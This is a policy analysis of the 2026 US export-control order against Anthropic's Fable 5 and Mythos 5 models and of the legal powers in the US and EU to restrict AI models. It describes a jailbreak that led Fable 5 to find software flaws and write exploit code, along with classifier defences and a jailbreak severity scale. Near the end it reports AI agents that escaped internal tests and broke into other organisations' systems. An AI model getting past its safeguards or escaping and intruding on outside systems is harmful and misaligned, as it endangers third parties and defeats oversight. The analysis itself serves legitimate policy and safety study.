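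Publication can also build trust. A government test is supposed to give people outside the company a second opinion, and they cannot rely on an opinion they never see. People may suspect favouritism if the government clears a model in secret, or a political grudge if it restricts one. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in June that the order should not become a way to punish companies for political reasons. Secrecy may also drive customers away. Five Democratic senators wrote in August that companies and foreign governments might switch to Chinese models if access to American ones depended on a "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

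Distance from political officials protects testers from pressure. Critics told ABC News that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that officials have done this, but such evidence would be hard to find while the findings are secret. The Red Book committee pointed out that even the perception of political influence can discredit an assessment.

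Publishing test data and keeping testers independent of the president can partly substitute for each other. When testers close to the president publish their data, outsiders can see if a conclusion does not follow from it. Officials who want a particular answer cannot fire testers who answer to someone else, even if those testers work in secret. By November, CAISI had lost much of the protection that publication gives and had little independence from the White House.

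Publication would be easier to restore. Officials tied the June halt to implementing the executive order, and the framework has been ready since August. The five senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, and CAISI could use the same format for its test reports.

Congress would probably have to pass a law to restore CAISI's distance from the White House. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether to move it out of NIST. That would make CAISI harder to abolish or ignore, but it would not prevent a repeat of what happened in April unless the law also limited the White House's power to remove the director.

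## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that left early government access to frontier models voluntary, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. The controls lasted 18 days. Much of what is known about them comes from unnamed people on both sides, whose accounts conflict.

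### The two models and the quarrel over access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offers it only to partners in Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the company's strongest hacking models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 is for general use and relies heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect risky requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the request is sent to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

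Officials were already unhappy about who had access to Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it promptly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

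### From release to shutdown and back

The times below are US Eastern. Most come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Weeks before launch | The US government, UK AISI and private testers try to break Fable 5's safeguards |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
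| By 11 June | Amazon researchers find a jailbreak in Fable 5 and tell Anthropic |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models are offline for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again |
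| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Accounts differ on how Jassy's warning reached Bessent. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy mentioned the jailbreak on a scheduled call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Bessent. He did, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. But in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

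The letter covered users abroad and also foreign nationals in the United States, because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and many of its own staff were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Whether export law allows such an order is disputed.

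### How serious the jailbreak was

The Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify software flaws when it should have declined. On 12 June, Anthropic described the flaws as few, minor and already known. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that those concerns centred on this kind of code, known as a proof of concept. Security teams use it to confirm that a flaw is real, but an attacker can also use it as a starting point.

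Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the behaviour routine defensive work and said the researchers had needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing repairs. A script can test a repair by trying to trigger the flaw, so Moussouris and Amazon may be describing the same code differently.

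Moussouris gave a second opinion on the paper but did not replicate its findings. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic passage quoted by Willison (2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years arguing that broad export controls harm security work. She also appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter against the order, but their signatures are poor evidence about what Amazon found.

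The administration considered the jailbreak serious. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, also called the issue serious but thought Anthropic should be able to resolve it easily.

Anthropic places the jailbreak in its "safety margin", meaning the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. That is a little generous. The list Anthropic later published of what Fable 5 should block includes developing exploits, so even one exploit demonstration looks like a real failure of the safeguard. How much this failure mattered depends on uplift.

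### Whether other models could do the same

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also tested whether eight models could demonstrate the exploit, and all succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, had spoken to technical staff involved and told Axios that the findings did not appear to be unique to Anthropic's models.

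An administration official told Axios that other models did not match Mythos and therefore did not pose the same kind of threat. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, because Mythos could be the best hacking model in the world even if this jailbreak unlocked only skills that many models have. Anthropic has a great deal at stake in the comparison, but others can repeat it with public models once they have the test material. The government has not published a comparison with a different result.

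### What evidence the government shared

Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. But Anthropic already had a report from Amazon that it believed was the basis for the order.

Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in Dawn. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials suspected a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The evidence behind the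 suspicion is not public.

Concern about Chinese access would help explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. A way around Fable 5's safeguards matters much less for Mythos 5, which trusted partners already use with fewer safeguards.

The Amazon paper and the NSA's review also remain unpublished, so outsiders can check either side's reasoning only through summaries by interested parties.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

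Sacks wrote that officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said the administration issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic patched the problem. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem.

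The two sides also disagree about how long they talked. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. People on Anthropic's side said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon and made the 90-minute demand at about 1 pm, without giving details of the threat.

Anthropic did not withdraw the models before the letter arrived, nearly three hours after the deadline. It is less clear whether it refused to fix them. Security experts said a fix would take weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. In practice, then, Anthropic could comply within 90 minutes only by withdrawing the models. Amodei could have offered to pause Fable 5 while engineers looked at the problem, but no published account shows that he did.

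Accounts also differ on whether the government approved the launch of Fable 5. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, while a source close to the company told Axios only that the government did not object. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said publicly that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so officials who tested the model before launch should also have known that a jailbreak was possible.

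### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that talks had stalled by 16 June. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, but they eventually accepted much less.

A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic then made more changes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them.

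On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reported that the NSA had been using Mythos and was affected by the order. Fable 5 stayed offline for another five days. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but officials could name everyone who would be using it.

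#### The new classifier

The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The limit on detail matters because an attacker who kept trying would probably get past the classifier eventually. The 99 percent figure covers only one technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet.

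The classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people when real misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests use the technique, and the classifier catches 99 percent of these but flags 1 percent of harmless requests. It would stop 99 attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests.

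Opus 4.8 still answers flagged requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that this gives defenders a weaker model for their daily work, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos.

#### CAISI's tests and Anthropic's promises

Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published its results, and Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with the US official's statement that CAISI rejected the company's first changes. Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but weak against this technique.

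Anthropic also made promises. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three:

- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

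Nobody outside the talks knows whether the classifier or the promises mattered more. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick attributing the withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but notes it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

### Which checks came before the order

| Check | Who did it | When |
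|---|---|---|
| Attempts to break Fable 5's safeguards | US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic | Before launch |
| Review of Amazon's findings | NSA | Before the order |
| First comparison with other public models | Anthropic | By the evening of 12 June |
| Outside reading of the Amazon paper | Moussouris | Around the time of the order; accounts differ |
| The government's own tests of the problem | Agencies that the official did not name | Unclear |
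| Fuller comparison with other models | Anthropic | Announced on 30 June |
| Tests of the changed safeguards | CAISI and the NSA | After the order |

The NSA's review is the only government check of Amazon's findings that clearly came before the order. It took about a day at most, and it is unclear whether the agency repeated the test or only read the report. The NSA was also not a disinterested judge if, as the Post reported, it had been asking for export controls before the jailbreak existed. The best-documented work by government testers came later and examined whether Anthropic's repair was good enough, not whether the original finding justified a shutdown.

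### The case for acting first

The best argument for acting first starts from Anthropic's own warnings. In April it said that Mythos was too dangerous to release publicly and that the consequences for public safety and national security "could be severe" (Albergotti, 2026, *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*). Two months later it released the same kind of model to the public with safeguards, and within days Amazon, a credible company, found a flaw in them. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had an obvious reason not to exaggerate.

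Officials could not know on 12 June whether the hole led to anything worse. If it did, criminals could have used the model while the government was still checking. A shutdown can be reversed, as this one was, but a successful attack on a bank cannot. The shutdown also gave Anthropic a strong reason to improve the classifier quickly.

This argument depends on the jailbreak being a sign of worse ones to come, because the jailbreak itself seems to have provided little or no uplift. But Anthropic had said before the order that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. That likelihood was already a reason to worry about releasing Fable 5 at all, and Amazon's report added only a little to it.

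### The case against

Opponents can reply that officials didn't run Amazon's tests on other public models, a check that would have been quick and decisive. Anthropic had results for at least GPT-5.5 by the evening of the order. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to one of those models. Defenders could switch too, but those who lost access to Mythos had no equal substitute.

A restriction based on nationality was also a poor response to a jailbreak, which American criminals can use as easily as foreign ones. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the administration's aim, because it cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to use the model for defence.

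The order may also make companies less willing to share findings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might become less open with the government, according to Nolan. Amazon's engineers joked that their company had "snitched". A government that depends on voluntary reports has reason not to respond drastically to minor ones.

On the public evidence, a pause of a day or two to compare Fable 5 with other models would have been easy to defend. Keeping it offline for more than two weeks after Anthropic had offered such a comparison is much harder to defend. Solid evidence that a Chinese group had used Mythos could change this judgement, at least for Mythos 5, but the government has not released any.

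### A common scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

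The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores four things:

- Capability gain is the uplift that the jailbreak gives an attacker.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
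- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level, for instance if no repair is possible soon, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a textbook example of a database attack is rated CJS-0. Another example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it before then would have been serious, but one that reveals it now adds nothing, since every security scanner can find it.

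If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0, however easy it was to find and use. Officials who thought it unlocked dangerous abilities would have to score it higher on capability gain. The scale would not have settled the argument in June, but it would have focused both sides on capability gain, which they could test.

Who does the scoring would also matter. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe their findings are and decide alone when to fix the flaws. Under a common scale, developers would still have a motive to choose low scores, and officials would still have a motive to choose high ones.

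Another weakness is that capability gain depends on what everyone else has released. If one developer releases a powerful hacking model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model score as less severe, because attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The public would be in more danger than before, even though each score might be correct. The draft also does not specify the level at which a government should step in.

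## Legal authority to restrict an AI model

Legal authority allows a particular official to take a particular action after establishing certain facts. The law seldom includes "this system is dangerous" among those facts.

Legislatures usually base powers on facts that officials can prove and courts can verify, such as a sale to a banned buyer or a false statement to a regulator. If testers find that a chatbot gives detailed help with attacks on water systems, an American export official must check whether a foreigner has received controlled technology. The EU's AI Office must check whether the developer assessed and reduced the risk as the AI Act requires, and a data protection regulator must check whether the developer misused personal data. All three might find no breach, which would leave the chatbot as dangerous as before.

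Regulators can also restrict an AI model without finding that it is dangerous. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority cited privacy and the lack of age checks, and had not found that the model could do anything dangerous. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks.

### Export controls in the United States

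The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Commerce cited two provisions in its June 2026 letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

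One legal authority for restricting an AI model is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, which covers emerging technologies. According to the text on FindLaw, the president leads a group of agencies that identifies technologies essential to national security. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology and whether controls would slow its spread or hold back American research. They must also allow a period for public comment. The Commerce Department then sets controls on the identified technologies, and it can use interim controls, such as telling a company that it needs a licence.

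The wording suggests that identification has to come first, even for an interim control. Four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the department had gone through the process before it restricted the models and, if not, why it thought it could skip it. Representative Sam Liccardo's office published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

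The other provision, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bureau reviews applications for such a licence with a presumption of denial.

Lawyers call this kind of notice an is-informed letter. It takes effect at once, without a general rule, and the government does not normally publish it. Commerce has often sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains. The same article calls the Anthropic order unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick threatened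 Anthropic with civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter.

Under section 744.22, officials had to find an unacceptable risk that certain countries' military intelligence services would use Fable 5, but they did not have to establish that the model was dangerous. The jailbreak that Amazon reported is only indirect evidence of that risk. Proof of the suspected Chinese access to Mythos would be much more relevant.

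A company that objects to an is-informed letter has few options. The Administrative Procedure Act usually lets people ask a US court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary, but section 4821 (text on GovInfo) exempts export-control functions from the act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds what Congress authorised, though the second argument is hard to win if the agency's reading of the statute is at all plausible. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended repealing a similar exemption in an earlier export law, but Congress included one in the 2018 act.

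### Whether remote use of a model is an export

A developer that sends a model's weights to someone abroad has made an export. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, only answers to the prompts they send to a server. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

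For the June order to be lawful as applied to ordinary users, four premises have to hold:

1. The models, or the answers they give, are items that the regulations cover.
2. A person who uses a model remotely receives such an item.
3. This counts as an export if the user is abroad, or as a deemed export if the user is a foreign national in the United States.
4. It carries an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in a listed country.

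#### Are the models covered?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, treats the weights as the easiest case because they are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might be able to rely on an exception for software that is already widely available. This argument fits badly with the essay's main point, because if users never get a copy of the model, Anthropic has hardly published it.

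#### Does the user receive anything covered?

Commerce's past advice makes it hard to argue that users receive the model. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that selling computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the regulations, because the provider sends the customer no software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which is the information Anthropic lacked in June. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people who run software on a server without downloading it.

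These opinions help Anthropic but do not settle the matter. The customers in the 2009 case ran their own programs and data, whereas Anthropic supplies the model's capabilities as well as the computers. The 2014 opinion found no export of software but added that there "may be export of technology". In *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins also cautions that the opinions depend on their particular facts.

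Commerce could argue that access to a model amounts to possession because of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The analogy works only for users inside the United States, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) has no such exception for sending an item abroad.

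Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explains how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be technology, and the user clearly receives it. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick's letter required a licence for the models, not for particular answers, and named no controlled item that the answers would help someone build.

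#### Is it an export or a deemed export?

A deemed export requires a "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, this happens when a foreign national inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code orally or in writing. A conversation with Fable 5 does not reveal the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that the bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. An answer containing controlled technology could count as a written exchange, so this premise too is easier to defend for some answers than for the model as a whole.

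By contrast, Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights probably do receive the technology. Rozenshtein notes that excluding them could remove some of the people needed to fix the problem.

#### Is the risk of the right kind?

Section 744.22 is about military intelligence in a short list of countries, but the order also covered a hospital in Canada. Commerce could reply that Anthropic did not know its users' nationality and that anyone can pass on the model's answers. The R Street Institute points out that Americans can pass them on too, which the order did nothing to prevent.

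Rozenshtein thinks Commerce could justify a ban on all foreign access only as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop dangerous answers. If the jailbreak gave attackers little or no extra help, Commerce loses much of its legal justification for such a broad ban.

The export argument is therefore strong for weights, arguable for answers that contain controlled information, and weak for ordinary use. Commerce did not abandon the argument when it eased the order. Reddie quotes the letter of 26 June, which lifted the licence requirement for "deemed exports and reexports" to the foreign employees of approved organisations. This wording implies that their use of Mythos 5 would otherwise have needed a licence.

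On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the judge with little to decide.

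### The Remote Access Security Act

On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would fill the gap by letting Commerce regulate "remote access" as well as exports. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Commerce would no longer need to show that a prompt and an answer amount to an export. The bill would also cover a foreign engineer in California who uses a model on a server in Virginia.

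Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce does not yet have this power, and the bill's sponsors seem to have thought the same. In the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Mike Lawler, the Republican who wrote the bill, said existing controls do not apply to remote access. Gabe Amo, a Democrat, said more cautiously that the law does not "explicitly" cover it.

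This is good evidence of what members of Congress believed in January but weaker evidence of what the 2018 act means. Courts give little weight to a later Congress's view of an earlier statute, and Congress sometimes passes a law to clarify an existing power. The debate also focused mostly on Chinese companies renting time on American chips, not on people using American models.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22, but it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where an earlier version had also stalled. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) listed no further action as of June. The Senate's version is more specific and, according to Latham & Watkins, mentions access for training AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, hack computers or carry out abusive surveillance. If neither version passes before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will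 have to reintroduce the bill. Even if one passes, Commerce would have to write regulations specifying which items need a licence.

### Other American powers and proposals

Commentators have looked for a better legal basis in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. The Treasury already uses it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. The act does not allow controls on "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argued that this exemption protects Fable's output.

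According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the export regulations lack the emergency-powers law's protection for informational materials. However, section 4817 forbids Commerce to use that section to control technology that the emergency-powers law protects. A court ruling that a model's answers are informational materials could therefore also weaken the government's power to restrict the model through export controls.

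Commerce could also put model weights on its general list of controlled items. The Biden administration did so, but President Trump's Commerce Department rescinded the rule in May 2025. A new listing would stop a developer from sending weights abroad without a licence, but it would not affect people who only send prompts. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies and require them to fill government orders first, but these powers are of little use for taking a product off the market.

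The government can also refuse to buy from a company. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record supporting these actions "slim". Such a designation can badly damage a company, but the public can keep using its models.

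Rozenshtein wants Congress to write a framework for restricting frontier models, with standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for something similar days before the order. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, in light of an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism.

Congress had not passed a law of this kind by early December 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is one of the more demanding proposals. As introduced, it would create a testing programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no standard that a model would have to pass, so it is closer to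 compulsory testing than to licensing.

A licensing law would need a standard for when officials can restrict a model. Hoefer (2026) distinguishes two in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*. The first, an uplift standard, would let officials restrict a model only if it gives an adversary something not already available elsewhere. The second would let them restrict any model with a certain dangerous capability, even if other models on the market have it too. Anthropic's defence in June relied on the uplift standard.

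Hoefer thinks people underrate the case for a capability standard. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may take too long. A capability standard is also easier to apply, because officials do not have to track every other model. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive ability, so the standard could cover all of them. A sensible law might use capability to decide which models the government tests and uplift to decide which ones it restricts. No published rule currently links a CAISI result to any particular restriction.

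### The European Union's powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers designed for general-purpose AI models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. For models on the market before the duties began, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

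#### Article 91: requests for information

The Commission can ask a provider for the documents that the act requires it to keep, or for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) adds that the scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request if the panel gives good reasons. The Commission does not have to suspect that a model is dangerous, but it must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. It can fine a provider that gives false or incomplete information.

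#### Article 92: evaluations

If the documents are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can test the model. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the member states' AI Board before testing, and it can bring in independent experts.

Before August, the Commission relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models. In May, OpenAI gave it access to a new model, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect.

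The detailed rules for evaluations, published on EUR-Lex, took effect on 10 August. According to the law firm CMS, the draft allowed the Commission to require access to source code, model weights and the systems that host a model. CCIA Europe's *Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements on GPAI Model Evaluations* (2026) asked for stronger safeguards for the models' security and for companies' rights of defence. The security concern is reasonable, because every additional copy of the weights creates another opportunity for theft. Testing on the developer's computers would reduce this risk, but the developer could then watch the tests.

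#### Article 93: restriction and recall

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with a provider's basic duties, such as documentation
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk to the EU
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

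The condition for requiring risk reduction comes closest to a test of whether a model is dangerous. The article does not expressly require an evaluation for a recall, even though a recall is more drastic. The Commission would still have to show that a recall was necessary, which would be difficult without good evidence. It can also talk to the provider first and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding.

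Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot restrict a model from the European market and that fines are the limit of its power. He is partly right, because the AI Act lets the Commission request a withdrawal, but the Commission cannot switch off a server in California. However, it can fine a provider that ignores the request, so a company with a large European business could not treat it as optional. Scannell's point is more convincing for open-weight models, since people can keep using copies they have already downloaded.

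#### Article 94: the provider's rights

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that providers have the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on product safety checks, with any necessary changes. The Commission must give the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. It must also hear the provider before acting, allowing at least ten working days. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The provider can also ask the EU courts to annul a decision.

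#### Article 101: fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must show that the provider, intentionally or through negligence, broke the act, ignored a request for information or measures, or refused access for an evaluation. The provider can see the Commission's file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

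For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum penalty would be $600 million. This gives the company a strong reason to cooperate, but it would not stop an attack in progress.

### The Commission, Anthropic and OpenAI

By early December 2026, the Commission had used only its power to request information from the two companies whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 AI companies at the end of August.

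On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel. Following the panel's advice, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor use of their models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

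On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Opening them would not mean that it had found a breach.

#### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release covers the incidents, because the developers were testing models internally when the agents got out.

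The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". Although the agents affected real companies, the act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which describes a planned experiment better than an accident. The Commission therefore needs another argument, and its officials have suggested two.

The Commission told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market. If so, the exemption would end before any public release. The act's preamble gives this reading some support, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes only if, among other things, the use does not affect people's rights.

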